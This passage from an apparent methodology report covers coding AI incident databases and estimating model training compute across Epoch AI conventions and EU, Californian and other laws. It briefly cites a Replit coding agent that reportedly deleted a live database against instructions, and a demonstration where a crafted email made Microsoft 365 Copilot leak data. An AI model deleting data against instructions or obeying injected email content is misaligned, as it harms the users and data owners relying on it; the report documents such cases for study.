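The bottom row adds up a language model's estimates for each entry. OpenAI's statement and the review of personas account for almost all of that row's 2025 total. The problem grew threefold, sixfold, nearly tenfold or at least 5,000-fold in a year, depending on the row.

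The individual cases tripled in both databases, but this is weak evidence of a trend because the numbers are tiny and the two databases draw on much the same news. Mengesha and colleagues designed their search to report no trend when either year has fewer than three full matches. Under that rule, neither the AIID search nor the cleaned AIM figures can support one. The cleaned records are still useful as a list of documented cases.

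Pattern articles are worth keeping, since OpenAI's statement gives more information about scale than any number of individual stories. A database can store them as a separate type of record, with the population, the period and the estimated number of people affected, and leave them out of the incident count. AIID's editors accept a report as an incident only if they can say what happened, to whom and in what setting. A report that fails this test can still enter the database as an "issue".

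Safety tests and research demonstrations also need their own label. In July 2025, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a company's live database despite repeated instructions not to change anything. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, but nobody documented harm to a customer. AIR codes the deletion as realised harm and the Copilot flaw as a demonstration. Only 184 of its 487 records involve realised harm, so an analyst who counted every record as a harmful event would overstate the number of such events by a factor of about 2.6.

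### Choosing and filling in the fields

Even a simple event can produce conflicting values. One AIID entry concerns an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey, where a robot punctured a can of bear repellent. According to one report, one worker was in critical condition and 54 others needed treatment. According to another, 24 workers were sent to hospital. A field called "number injured" could therefore contain 24, 54 or 55. Separate fields for people treated and people sent to hospital would remove most of the confusion, if the editors define them before they start reading.

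Existing databases record different fields. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, compared AIID with AIAAIC as they stood in September 2024. AIID had no field for location, sector or the name of the AI system, while AIAAIC had none for a summary or the people affected. Neither had a field for severity or cause. AIID now has a field for the systems involved, but editors do not have to research those systems for older incidents, so a search by system may miss them.

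The OECD has proposed a common set of fields. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, started with 88 candidate criteria from AIID, AIM, an OECD portal for product recalls and an OECD scheme for classifying AI systems. They kept the ten criteria that appeared in at least three of these sources and added 19 that they considered essential. Of the resulting 29 criteria, seven are mandatory:

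- title
- description
- how the AI system is related to the incident
- information about the person or organisation submitting it
- supporting material
- severity, from "hazard" to "disaster"
- type of harm

Everything else is optional, including the date, the country and the names of the system and its developer. A short mandatory list makes reports easier to submit, but a record that meets the OECD's requirements may lack the date or country needed to place it in a yearly or national series. Perset and colleagues let other organisations make more criteria mandatory. A database meant to track trends should require at least the date and country, and accept "unknown" as an answer.

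When the date is unclear, coders need a fixed order of preference. AIID's editors use the date of the event if they can, then the date on which harm first occurred, then the date of a court filing or first report. They use the article's publication date only as a last resort. If coders also record which type of date they used, analysts can exclude the least reliable ones.

In AIM, a language model fills in most of the fields, including the summary, harm type, severity and country. It uses three articles from different outlets, chosen by how highly each outlet ranks in its own country. The model fills in these fields only once, when the entry is added to the monitor, so the record may never include facts that emerge later. For example, an entry written in the first four days after Hugging Face disclosed its breach could not have named the developer.

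AIM classifies an event as an "incident" or a "hazard" by majority vote among its articles. If the model classifies two of an event's three articles as describing a hazard, AIM records the event as a hazard. Voting protects against one badly written article. But if three outlets rewrite the same news agency story, their articles count as three votes even though they provide only one piece of evidence.

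### Coding with different taxonomies

A taxonomy is a fixed set of categories that coders apply to every record. The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* includes three. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University developed one that describes harm. The Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy covers the technical causes of an incident. The MIT taxonomy sorts incidents by type of risk, who or what caused them, whether they were caused deliberately, and at what stage they were caused.

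| | CSET | GMF | MIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | What harm occurred, and in what setting? | What was the system for, how did it work, and what failed? | What kind of risk was it, and how did it arise? |
| Size | 70 criteria | 18 criteria | 7 domains with 24 subdomains, plus 3 questions about cause |
| Coders | People | People | Language model |
| Incidents coded | 214 by 2024 | 188 by 2024 | About 1,600 |

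The CSET and GMF counts come from Paeth and colleagues. AIID had just over 750 incidents when they wrote, so people had applied each taxonomy to less than a third of the database. The MIT figure comes from the MIT AI Incident Tracker's *How is AI harming us?* and shows the main attraction of using a language model.

To compare records coded under different taxonomies, analysts use a crosswalk, a table that translates one set of categories into another. A crosswalk from three MIT categories might look like this:

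| MIT | OECD framework | CSET | GMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | Partial: "overreliance and intentional misuse" | Partial: financial loss | **No equivalent** if the system worked as intended |
| Lack of capability or robustness | Partial: "direct cause", "contributing factor" or "failure to act" | No single equivalent; depends on the resulting harm | Technical failure, "known" or "potential" |
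| Discrimination and toxicity | Partial: harm to human or fundamental rights | Partial: human rights violation | Only where a technical failure caused it |

GMF classifies technical failures, so it has no category for most fraud. A criminal who clones someone's voice, for example, is using a system that works as designed. Paeth and colleagues note the same gap for deepfakes and for some harms to society as a whole. The MIT AI Incident Tracker shows fraud and manipulation making up a growing share of incidents every year from 2021 to 2025, so an analyst who translated these records into GMF and dropped those left blank would miss much of that growth.

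Crosswalks also work better in one direction than the other. The OECD puts intentional misuse in the same category as overreliance, such as a doctor accepting a wrong treatment suggestion from an AI tool. Most MIT fraud cases fit this category, but somebody with only the OECD code would have to reread the reports to pick them out again.

A crosswalk should therefore mark missing translations explicitly. Kumar and colleagues translated AIR's records into ten security risks for AI agents listed by OWASP, a software-security organisation. They assigned at least one risk to 451 records and marked the other 36 "out of scope", so a user can tell that somebody considered them. Because 350 records have more than one risk, the category totals add up to 964, nearly twice the number of records, and should not be read as a count of incidents.

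The alternative to a crosswalk is to recode all the original reports under one taxonomy. The AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* gives this as one reason to use language models. Recoding avoids poor translations between taxonomies, but it is possible only if the editors kept the reports.

### Keeping "unknown" separate from "no"

News stories leave out much of the information needed to fill in a taxonomy. AIR, for example, has fields for the safety controls around an agent and whether they worked. For 390 of its 487 records, the sources don't mention how any control performed. Kumar and colleagues code this missing information as "unknown". If they had coded it as "no", the catalogue would appear to show that 80% of the events happened without a working safeguard.

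If a control had failed in 60 of the 97 records with information, the failure rate among those records would be 62%. Across the whole catalogue, the rate could be anywhere between 12%, if no control failed in the remaining records, and 92%, if one failed in all of them. The 62% may be too high as an estimate for the catalogue, because sources may be more likely to mention a control when it fails. AIR leaves this field out of its statistics.

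Poorly designed forms can create the same problem. Six of the OECD framework's 29 criteria are single checkboxes, including one for whether the incident is linked to the system's training data. An empty box might mean that the submitter found no link, didn't know or skipped the question. Most members of the public can't know what a model was trained on, so an empty box will rarely be evidence that there was no link.

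AIID's editors leave out routine "Unknown" tags. This keeps the entries short, but analysts can't tell whether an editor looked for the information. A database can hide these values on its public pages and still store them. Four codes cover most cases:

- **No:** a source supports the answer "no".
- **Unknown:** a coder looked, but the sources don't settle the question.
- **Not coded:** nobody has looked yet.
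- **Not applicable:** the question makes no sense for this incident.

Some answers are uncertain rather than missing. GMF coders label each cause as "known" or "potential", and AIR flags records where it is debatable whether the agent itself acted. Analysts can use these labels to test how much the doubtful cases affect a result. Among the AIR records in which an agent acted, 33% involved realised harm. That share could be as low as 27% or as high as 42%, depending on how the doubtful records are resolved.

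### Checking whether coders agree

If two people code the same incidents independently, their agreement shows how clear the categories are. The simplest measure is the percentage of incidents on which they agree, but this can be high by chance. For example, if 95% of incidents are minor, two coders who label every incident "minor" without reading the reports will agree every time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, with the agreement that would arise by chance, *p*ₑ, if both coders used each category as often as they did but assigned it at random:

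κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. Suppose that two coders sort 100 incidents into "serious" and "not serious":

| | Coder B: serious | Coder B: not serious |
|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: serious** | 10 | 10 |
| **Coder A: not serious** | 5 | 75 |

The two coders agree on 85 of the 100 incidents, so *p*ₒ is 0.85. Coder A chose "serious" 20% of the time and coder B 15%. By chance, both would choose "serious" for 0.20 × 0.15 = 3% of incidents and "not serious" for 0.80 × 0.85 = 68%, so *p*ₑ is 0.71. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71), or about 0.48. On a widely used scale, this is only "moderate" agreement. Of the 85 incidents they agree on, 75 are ones both coded "not serious". They agree on just 10 of the 25 incidents that either of them considered serious.

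Kappa is meaningful only if the coders work independently. In AIR, a second person checked all 487 records but could see the existing labels. This is a good way to find mistakes, but people tend to accept an answer that is already in front of them, so Kumar and colleagues rightly report no agreement statistic.

Experts can disagree a great deal even with detailed instructions. In a pilot study, MIT researchers asked two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research to code ten AIID incidents independently. The researchers measured agreement on ordered scales with a weighted kappa, which penalises a disagreement between 1 and 4 more than one between 2 and 3. Agreement was 0.31 for severity of harm and 0.56 for the level of risk under the EU AI Act. A severity trend based on one person's ratings could therefore look quite different if somebody else had rated the incidents.

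### How accurate language models are as coders

The MIT team then tested eight language models against labels that the two reviewers had settled on after discussion. On severity, cause and broad type of risk, several models agreed with those labels at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other. The models did much worse on the EU risk levels, where four of the eight had a negative kappa.

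To improve this, the team had one of the models, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, study the disagreements and propose clearer instructions. With the new instructions, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the reviewers' agreement on all five taxonomies. But the team developed and tested the instructions on the same ten incidents, so the improvement may not carry over to others. With so few incidents, changing one classification also moves a simple agreement score by ten percentage points. MIT plans a larger study and a separate set of human-coded incidents for later checks.

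The comparison also slightly favours the models. The human score measures agreement between two individuals who both make mistakes, whereas the models' scores measure agreement with a joint answer, after discussion has presumably removed some of those mistakes. A model can therefore beat the human score without being a better coder than either reviewer.

Mengesha and colleagues avoided this by treating the model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as one more coder and comparing its answers with each person's separately. They used it to check whether an incident matched both parts of a question, such as whether it involved a self-driving vehicle and whether it caused injury or damage.

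| Decision | Model and human, mean kappa | Human and human, mean kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving vehicles: full match | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Self-driving vehicles: injury or damage | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| Chatbots and self-harm: full match | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Chatbots and self-harm: right kind of user and conversation | 0.41 | 0.51 |

The model did well on the overall decision but worse than people on some of its parts. This may be because the coders could answer "true", "false" or "indeterminate" for each part, while the overall decision was simply yes or no. If one coder answers "false" and another "indeterminate", they disagree about that part but both reject the match. So the model may be good enough to find relevant incidents but still unreliable for filling in individual fields. Only three or four people coded each topic, and the researchers suspect one perfect score arose because somebody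 had seen the model's labels.

A model can also give different answers about the same incident when it is run again. When the MIT team ran each model three times on the same incidents, Opus 4.6 gave consistent answers 94% of the time on average, and Haiku 4.5 only 69%. Consistency makes results easier to reproduce, but a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

So language models are reasonable first coders for broad categories, as long as people check a sample. There is much less evidence that they can code severity and legal risk levels reliably, partly because experts don't agree on them either. The MIT AI Incident Tracker carries a warning that some incidents are probably still misclassified. Models write most of the records in the OECD's AIM, but its published methodology includes no comparable test against human coders.

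To check the model's coding, at least two people can code a random sample of incidents, plus extra cases from rare categories, without seeing the model's answers. Kappa should be reported separately for each field, since a good average can hide poor agreement on one field. If the human coders disagree with each other, the usual remedy is to rewrite the definition or merge categories, because a better model won't help when there is no agreed answer.

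### Storing where each value came from

A finished record should let an outside reader trace every value back to its evidence. AIR requires a working source and a word-for-word quotation for each record. It also rates confidence, marking 457 records high and 30 medium. The medium ratings are mostly due to the original source being unavailable. GMF stores the relevant passage and the coder's reasoning along with its labels. A quotation proves only that a source made a claim, but it lets others check whether the coder understood the claim correctly.

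For the Amazon accident, part of the stored information might look like this:

| Field | Value | Evidence | Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| People sent to hospital | 24 | Headline of the second report | Editor |
| People treated | 54 or 55 | The first report counts one critical case and "another 54" | Editor; flagged as uncertain |
| Type of harm | Physical | Both reports | Language model, checked by editor |
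| Safety control on the robot | Unknown | Neither report mentions one | Language model, not checked |

Each row also needs a date and the version of the coding rules. If a language model did the coding, the database should store its exact version and instructions, because a newer version may produce different codes. Mengesha and colleagues' software logs the model's name for every run, and AIR marks which codes came from an automatic rule rather than a person.

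When an editor corrects a value, the old value should stay in the record's history with the reason for the change. Record numbers should be permanent too. AIR never reassigns a number, so a researcher who cited a record in 2026 can still find it after later corrections and see what has changed. This takes more storage and some discipline, but far less work than reconstructing years of undocumented decisions after the editors who made them have left.

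## Estimating training compute on a common basis

An incident coder can take most values from the text of a report, but the compiler of a compute database often has to calculate them. Epoch AI's database has a training-compute figure for 1,429 of its 3,731 models (38%), and developers published few of these totals in a usable form. *What Carries Forward* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the official documents for 41 language-model releases against the criteria of an existing transparency index. Only two met the criterion for disclosing the compute of the final training run. Some others gave chip-hours without enough detail about the method or the stage of training.

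### Four methods in order of preference

Epoch AI uses the developer's published total for training compute if there is one. Otherwise it calculates the number of arithmetic operations from the model's size and training data or, if it can't do that, estimates compute from the hardware. When developers disclose almost nothing, it infers compute from the model's scores on standard benchmark tests.

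Counting works because training repeats the same arithmetic for every token, a word or part of a word. In the forward pass, the model makes a prediction, which takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as much arithmetic. Together that makes six operations:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

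The formula uses active parameters because many recent models are mixtures of experts, which contain many sub-networks and send each token through only a few. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters in total but uses 37 billion per token, so putting the total into the formula would overstate its compute 18-fold. Epoch AI's "Parameters" field holds the total.

The token count in the formula has to include repeats, so training on the same trillion tokens four times counts as four trillion. Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, an older manual, defines dataset size as the number of distinct datapoints. The current database gives the number of repeats for only 22% of models.

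The factor of six is an approximation, and *Hugging Carbon* (2026) puts the typical range at five to eight. The formula leaves out part of the computation for attention, the step in which a model relates each token to others, and this computation grows with the length of the text. The formula can also overcount in small models, because the table that converts tokens into numbers contains many parameters but needs almost no arithmetic. For the original Transformer of 2017, Epoch AI's layer-by-layer count is 310 million operations per token in the forward pass, while assuming two operations per parameter would give about 425 million.

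The hardware method starts from what the chips could have done:

training compute ≈ chips × training time × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical peak performance used to train the model. It is always well below 100%, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical for large runs but records a value for only 63 models. Peak performance depends on the number format, since chips process 16-bit numbers faster than 32-bit ones, and developers don't always name the format. Epoch AI prefers counting operations because that avoids assumptions about utilisation and number format.

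Even a developer's own total may need converting. In *EngGPT2*, Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues (2026) used the hardware method to estimate the compute for their Italian language model. They got 5.5×10²² FLOP for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. Counting from the 3 billion active parameters and 2.5 trillion tokens they reported gives 4.5×10²². The developer's figure is 22% higher, partly because "3 billion" is rounded down. A database should therefore record both a developer's total and how the developer obtained it.

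### One model by two routes

Beam, an open-weight model that the AI company Reflection released in November 2026, is a good example because Reflection published the inputs for both methods. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 23.4 billion active parameters and 23.8 trillion pre-training tokens. Counting therefore gives:

6 × 23.4×10⁹ × 23.8×10¹² ≈ 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP

Reflection pre-trained Beam on 6,144 NVIDIA GB300 chips over 21.9 days. Each chip has a 16-bit peak of 2,250 trillion operations per second, so at full speed they would have performed:

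6,144 × 21.9 days × 86,400 seconds × 2.25×10¹⁵ ≈ 2.6×10²⁵ FLOP

Utilisation averaged 18% while the chips were training, but only 77% of the 21.9 days went into steps that contributed to the final model. The rest included recovery from 103 interruptions and 1.7 days when Reflection used the cluster for other work. Multiplying by both percentages gives 3.6×10²⁴ FLOP, about 8% more than the count.

| Calculation for Beam's pre-training | FLOP | Compared with counting |
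|---|---|---|
| Counting operations | 3.3×10²⁴ | 1.0 |
| Hardware, 18% utilisation, 77% productive time | 3.6×10²⁴ | 1.1 |
| Hardware, 18% utilisation, no allowance for lost time | 4.7×10²⁴ | 1.4 |
| Hardware, 40% utilisation assumed | 1.05×10²⁵ | 3.1 |

The last row shows the estimate an outsider might have calculated from the chips and dates alone, using the middle of Epoch AI's typical range. It is three times too high and would put Beam's pre-training above 10²⁵ FLOP, a threshold in EU law.

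The close match between the first two rows is weaker evidence than it seems. Reflection calculated its utilisation by assuming six operations per active parameter, so both estimates use the same formula. The comparison does check the number of chips, the dates and the lost time. Throughput measured on the chips would provide a more independent check, but Epoch AI, which records it separately, has it for only 25 models, and it includes calculations that the chips repeat to save memory.

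DeepSeek-V3 shows how much the choice of peak speed matters. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), pre-training used 14.8 trillion tokens and 2.664 million GPU-hours on NVIDIA H800 chips. With 37 billion active parameters, the counting method gives 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP, which implies a utilisation of 35% relative to the chip's 16-bit peak. But DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit format, for which the nominal peak is twice as high, and utilisation relative to the 8-bit peak was 17%. An analyst who combined the 35% with the 8-bit peak would double the compute estimate.

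*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a later paper from DeepSeek, reports a measured speed of 385 trillion operations per second per chip, counting only the attention links from each token to earlier ones, which are the ones the model needs. Counting every possible link raises this to 432 trillion. If the whole run went at the same speed, the totals would be 3.7×10²⁴ and 4.1×10²⁴ FLOP. This well-documented run therefore has three defensible totals, depending on how much of the attention step is counted, and the highest is about 26% above the lowest.

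### Conventions to settle before comparing figures

Larger differences come from what a total includes. The table shows Epoch AI's practice on the main questions.

| Question | Epoch AI's practice | Effect of a different choice |
|---|---|---|
| Is a combined multiply-and-add one operation or two? | Two | Halves the total |
| Do 8-bit and 32-bit operations count equally? | Yes | Depends on the weights chosen |
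| Which parameters count in a mixture of experts? | Only those in the active experts | Raises Beam's total 21-fold |
| Does a model's total include its base model? | Yes | Can remove nearly all of a fine-tuned model's total |
| Does it include fine-tuning? | The field guide adds it to the total; the estimation guide gives it a separate column | Usually small, but growing |
| Does it include text generated during reinforcement learning? | No explicit rule | Potentially larger than pre-training |
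| Does it include making synthetic data or training a "teacher" model? | No explicit rule | Potentially large |
| Does it include failed runs and experiments? | No explicit rule | Often doubles the total or more |

Counting all number formats equally keeps the series simple, but an 8-bit operation needs less hardware than a 32-bit one, so anyone estimating cost or chip demand from compute also needs to know the format. Epoch AI uses a language model to fill in the number format field, with an error rate of 4% on a test set of 192 models.

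A fine-tuned model depends on all the earlier training, so it makes sense for its record to include the base model's compute. But if ten models are fine-tuned from the same base, adding up their totals would count the base's compute ten times. The database's training-time field, by contrast, leaves out the time spent on a base model that was already published, so dividing a fine-tuned model's compute by its training time would make its chips look implausibly fast.

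How fine-tuning is counted hardly mattered for DeepSeek-V3, where everything after pre-training and the extension to longer texts took 5,000 of 2.788 million chip-hours. DataHub's *All AI Models*, a copy of Epoch AI's dataset, also has a column for post-training compute, but the field guide doesn't define it. The missing definition matters more now that reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the developer's software adjusts it to make successful attempts more likely, has become a large part of training.

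Reflection ran Beam's reinforcement learning on about 10,500 chips for around four weeks, or roughly 7 million chip-hours, compared with 3.2 million for pre-training. For each chip that updated the model, four or five others generated attempts. Reflection reports no utilisation for this stage. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 5–20% for reinforcement learning in its main text and 1–10% in its appendix. Utilisation of 1% to 20% across all of Beam's chips would give between 6×10²³ and 1.1×10²⁵ FLOP, or from a sixth to more than three times the pre-training compute. A database should store pre-training and reinforcement learning compute separately, because a single total can't show which of them made a model's compute grow. It should also note whether the reinforcement learning figure includes generation.

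Synthetic data raises a similar problem. DeepSeek trained V3 partly on the outputs of a model from its R1 series, but V3's reported chip-hours cover only V3's own training. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting everything a developer spends upstream of the final system. Otherwise a developer could train a large teacher model, use its outputs to train a smaller one with less compute, and report only the second run, which the paper calls the "distillation loophole". That rule suits an assessment of one developer's project, but in a database it would add the same teacher's compute to the total of every model trained on its outputs. Linking each model's record to its teacher's would keep the information without double counting.

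Nobody has a reliable multiplier for failed runs and experiments. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimates that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run, with a median of 2.2. Some of the evidence comes from the developers of OPT-175B, who put their total cost at roughly twice that of the largest run. Denain and Wu compared three companies' spending on research compute with the estimated cost of their final runs, which accounted for 9.6% of the spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. These shares imply a much higher multiplier, about four to ten, but they measure money rather than operations and cover research that never led to a released model.

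The safest default is to record compute for the final training run in one field and any figure for wider development in another. Developers could make this easier by briefly stating their counting conventions. For example, *Samples, Sources, Space* (2026), a study of models trained on images of brain tissue, states that its compute figure counts two operations per multiply-and-add and excludes normalisation, data loading and abandoned training attempts.

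### What the confidence grades mean

Epoch AI grades each record by how far the true value could plausibly be from the recorded one. Each grade represents a 90% confidence interval, so about nine in ten true values should fall within the stated range if the grades are accurate.

| Grade | True value within a factor of | Range for an estimate of 10²⁵ FLOP | Typical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 | 3.3×10²⁴ to 3×10²⁵ | Developer reported all inputs, or all but utilisation |
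| Likely | 10 | 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ | Number format also unknown |
| Speculative | About 31 | 3.2×10²³ to 3.1×10²⁶ | Chips and training time known only from second-hand reports, as for GPT-4 |

The grade applies to the least certain of three values: compute, parameters and dataset size. Compute is usually the least certain, but a record with a well-documented compute estimate can get a poor grade because its dataset size is a guess. The intervals were introduced in June 2024, according to Epoch AI's changelog. Before that, the grades were verbal descriptions of how many assumptions an estimate required.

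Epoch AI's top grade, "Confident", may be too generous for some recent models. Epoch gives it to estimates that lack only the utilisation, because utilisation typically falls within a narrow range of 30–50%. That range fits Llama 3.1, for which Meta reported 38–43%, according to *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026). But two mixture-of-experts models, Beam and EngGPT2, averaged 18% and 21%. Among the small models tested in *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), those with 32 experts typically needed 1.69 times as many chip-hours as single-expert models matched for size, languages and length of training. "Likely" would be a safer grade for a mixture of experts whose chips and dates are known but whose utilisation is not.

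The best test of the grades would be to compare outside estimates with figures that developers later disclosed, but there are few such disclosures. The available checks are easier tests because the estimates use the developers' own data. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied general formulas to design details that DeepSeek had already published. It predicted that DeepSeek-V3 would need 2.9×10²⁴ FLOP and about 2.5 million chip-hours, about 10% below the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek had reported. Epoch AI's own entry for Llama 2 70B, which also uses the developer's data, gives 7.7×10²³ FLOP from hardware and 8.4×10²³ from counting.

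These results support the formulas when the inputs are known, but they don't test "Speculative" estimates, where outsiders have to guess the inputs and errors are likely to be largest. Keeping each original estimate after a developer discloses the true figure would eventually show how often the intervals contained it.

### From uncertain records to a growth rate

To estimate how fast compute is growing, analysts fit a straight line to its logarithm:

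log₁₀(compute) = *a* + *b* × year

A slope of *b* means that compute grows by a factor of 10 to the power of *b* each year, so a slope of 0.7 means about fivefold annual growth. The three grades correspond to errors of about 0.5, 1 and 1.5 in either direction on this base-10 logarithmic scale.

A trend can be much more certain than the individual records behind it, because independent errors partly cancel out. For example, suppose 50 models are spread evenly over five years, with compute growing exactly fivefold a year. The 90% interval for the estimated growth rate would be about 4.5 to 5.6 if every estimate were "Confident", 4.0 to 6.3 if all were "Likely", and 3.6 to 7.0 if all were "Speculative".

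With real data, analysts can get an interval by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing a random sample of the models, with replacement, and refitting the line. This already accounts for independent errors, because they make the recorded values scatter more widely around the line. Adding random noise to each value according to its grade would count those errors twice. The grades are more useful as weights:

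weight = 1 / (*s*² + *e*²)

Here *s* is the real spread of models around the trend, and *e* is the standard deviation of the estimation error. If errors are normally distributed on the logarithmic scale, *e* is about 0.29 for "Confident", 0.61 for "Likely" and 0.91 for "Speculative". A speculative record still contributes, but less than a well-documented one.

Bootstrapping misses errors that many records share. If an analyst assumes 40% utilisation for every model and the true figure is 20%, all the hardware-based compute estimates are double what they should be. Denain and Wu allow for this when they estimate companies' training costs. In each of 50,000 simulations, they draw a single utilisation value and apply it to all the models, so the errors can't cancel out across models.

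An error shared equally by all the compute estimates shifts the trend line up or down, but it changes the slope only if it drifts over time. Among 22 models with known utilisation, Epoch AI found that utilisation rose about 1.1-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 1.0 to 1.2. If every compute estimate came from hardware and assumed constant utilisation, a fitted growth rate of 4.1-fold a year would correspond to a true rate of about 4.5. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated growth of 4.1-fold a year for notable models, with a 90% interval of 3.7 to 4.6, so this assumption alone could cause an error nearly as large as the gap between the estimate and its upper bound.

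The drift may have reversed since then. If utilisation fell from 40% to 18% over five years as developers adopted mixtures of experts, and compute actually grew fivefold a year, hardware-based estimates calculated at a constant 40% would show 5.9-fold annual growth. Counted estimates would be unaffected. Analysts can test for this by fitting the trend separately to counted and hardware-based records, then repeating the hardware fit under assumptions of rising and falling utilisation.

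### Why benchmark-based estimates need separate treatment

To estimate compute from benchmark scores, Epoch AI first collects models whose compute and scores are both known. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve that shows how scores rise with compute. When a developer hasn't disclosed a model's compute, Epoch AI uses the curve to find the compute that would normally produce the model's score. Combining many benchmarks makes the estimate more stable, and Epoch AI checks it by leaving out some results and repeating the fit. It also considers what is known about the developer's computing resources.

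Estimating a model's training compute from its performance assumes that it turns compute into performance about as efficiently as the models used to fit the curve, but efficiency improves over time. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, notes that newer models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4 outperform older ones trained with the same compute. A curve fitted to older models would overestimate the compute of newer ones, and could make compute appear to grow faster than it did. Epoch AI reduced this problem for leading models from 2024 by fitting the curve only to models at least about as efficient as the Llama 3 family.

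Studies of how compute affects benchmark scores have to exclude compute estimates inferred from those scores, because the estimates already assume a relationship between the two. Suppose the curve used for the estimates links a score of 70% to 10²⁵ FLOP. One developer reached 70% with 3×10²⁴ FLOP and excellent training data, and another needed 3×10²⁵ with poor data. If neither disclosed its compute, both models would get an estimate of 10²⁵ and fall exactly on the curve. Including them in the study would make compute seem a better predictor of performance than it is and hide the benefit of good data.

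Epoch AI's database has a field for the estimation method, so analysts can filter these records out. But some of the most advanced developers are among those that disclose least, so the remaining data can leave out leading models. Denain's charts, for example, omit many of the top-performing models, including OpenAI's o1, because Epoch AI had no compute estimates for them. A trend fitted to the remaining models may not hold for developers that disclose too little to be included.

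## Using compute disclosures made under different laws

A developer that publishes no compute total may still have to calculate one for a regulator. Several laws apply to a model only if its training compute exceeds a threshold, and they differ in which compute counts toward it. The total calculated under a law can therefore differ from the total in a database for the same model, even when both are correct.

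### What each law counts

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their thresholds ten times higher, at 10²⁶ FLOP. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the New York and Illinois laws as inspired by SB 53.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Its safety rules also start at 10²⁶ FLOP, but apply only to systems that use the most advanced technology and could seriously affect people's lives or rights. In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the same threshold, with a lower one of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

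| Law | Threshold (FLOP) | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | Synthetic data | Who receives the compute figure | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Counts | Counts, though the attempts a model generates are a grey area | Counts unless publicly accessible | European Commission | A list of models, without figures |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Counts | Counts | Not mentioned | Nobody routinely | No figure required |
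| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10²⁶, plus other tests | "Cumulative" compute, not itemised | Not itemised | Not itemised | The science ministry receives the results of safety measures | No figure required |
| US executive order (2023–2025) | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for biological data | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Department of Commerce received reports on training | No figure required |

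The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) has the most detailed counting rules. The Commission asks providers to include all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 samples of synthetic data, keeps the best ten for training and doesn't make the data public, the compute for all 100 counts. The compute that went into an existing model also counts if the developer merges that model's weights into the new one or uses them as a starting point.

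Providers may leave out safety tests, exploratory research and failed experiments with synthetic data. They may also leave out training a teacher model, training reward models (which score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning) and calculations that chips repeat to save memory. Like Epoch AI, the Commission counts all number formats equally.

The guidelines don't mention reinforcement learning by name. The compute used to update the model's parameters clearly counts. The compute used to generate the model's attempts probably counts too, because those attempts look like private synthetic data, but a provider could argue otherwise. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

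A compute figure disclosed under these laws may also describe a model that doesn't exist yet. EU providers should estimate the total before the main pre-training run begins, and they have two weeks to notify the Commission once they know the model will pass the threshold. The notification remains on file even if the provider later abandons the run. SB 53 likewise covers a developer that "intends to use" enough compute.

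The total can also grow after release, because the Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after pre-training starts as work on the same model. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that another company that modifies the model generally becomes a provider itself if its changes take more than a third of the original model's training compute. A database that stores a compute figure disclosed under a law should therefore record the figure's date, whether the compute was planned or already used, and whose work it covers.

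Few of these figures reach the public. An EU notification must give the compute estimate to two significant figures and explain the method. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the Commission must publish and update a list of systemic-risk models while protecting trade secrets, but it need not publish their compute. According to the EU Code of Practice's *Model Documentation Form*, providers also keep technical documentation that the authorities see only on request. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026.

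In California, developers must publish a transparency report for each new frontier model. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the report's contents, which include the release date, supported languages and intended uses, but no compute figure. An outsider can infer only that the developer considers the model to be above 10²⁶ FLOP.

### One training programme, several totals

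Suppose a developer's work on one model used the compute below, in units of 10²⁴ FLOP. The figures are invented, but the proportions are plausible for a recent model.

| Component | Compute | In the EU total? | In the California total? |
|---|---|---|---|
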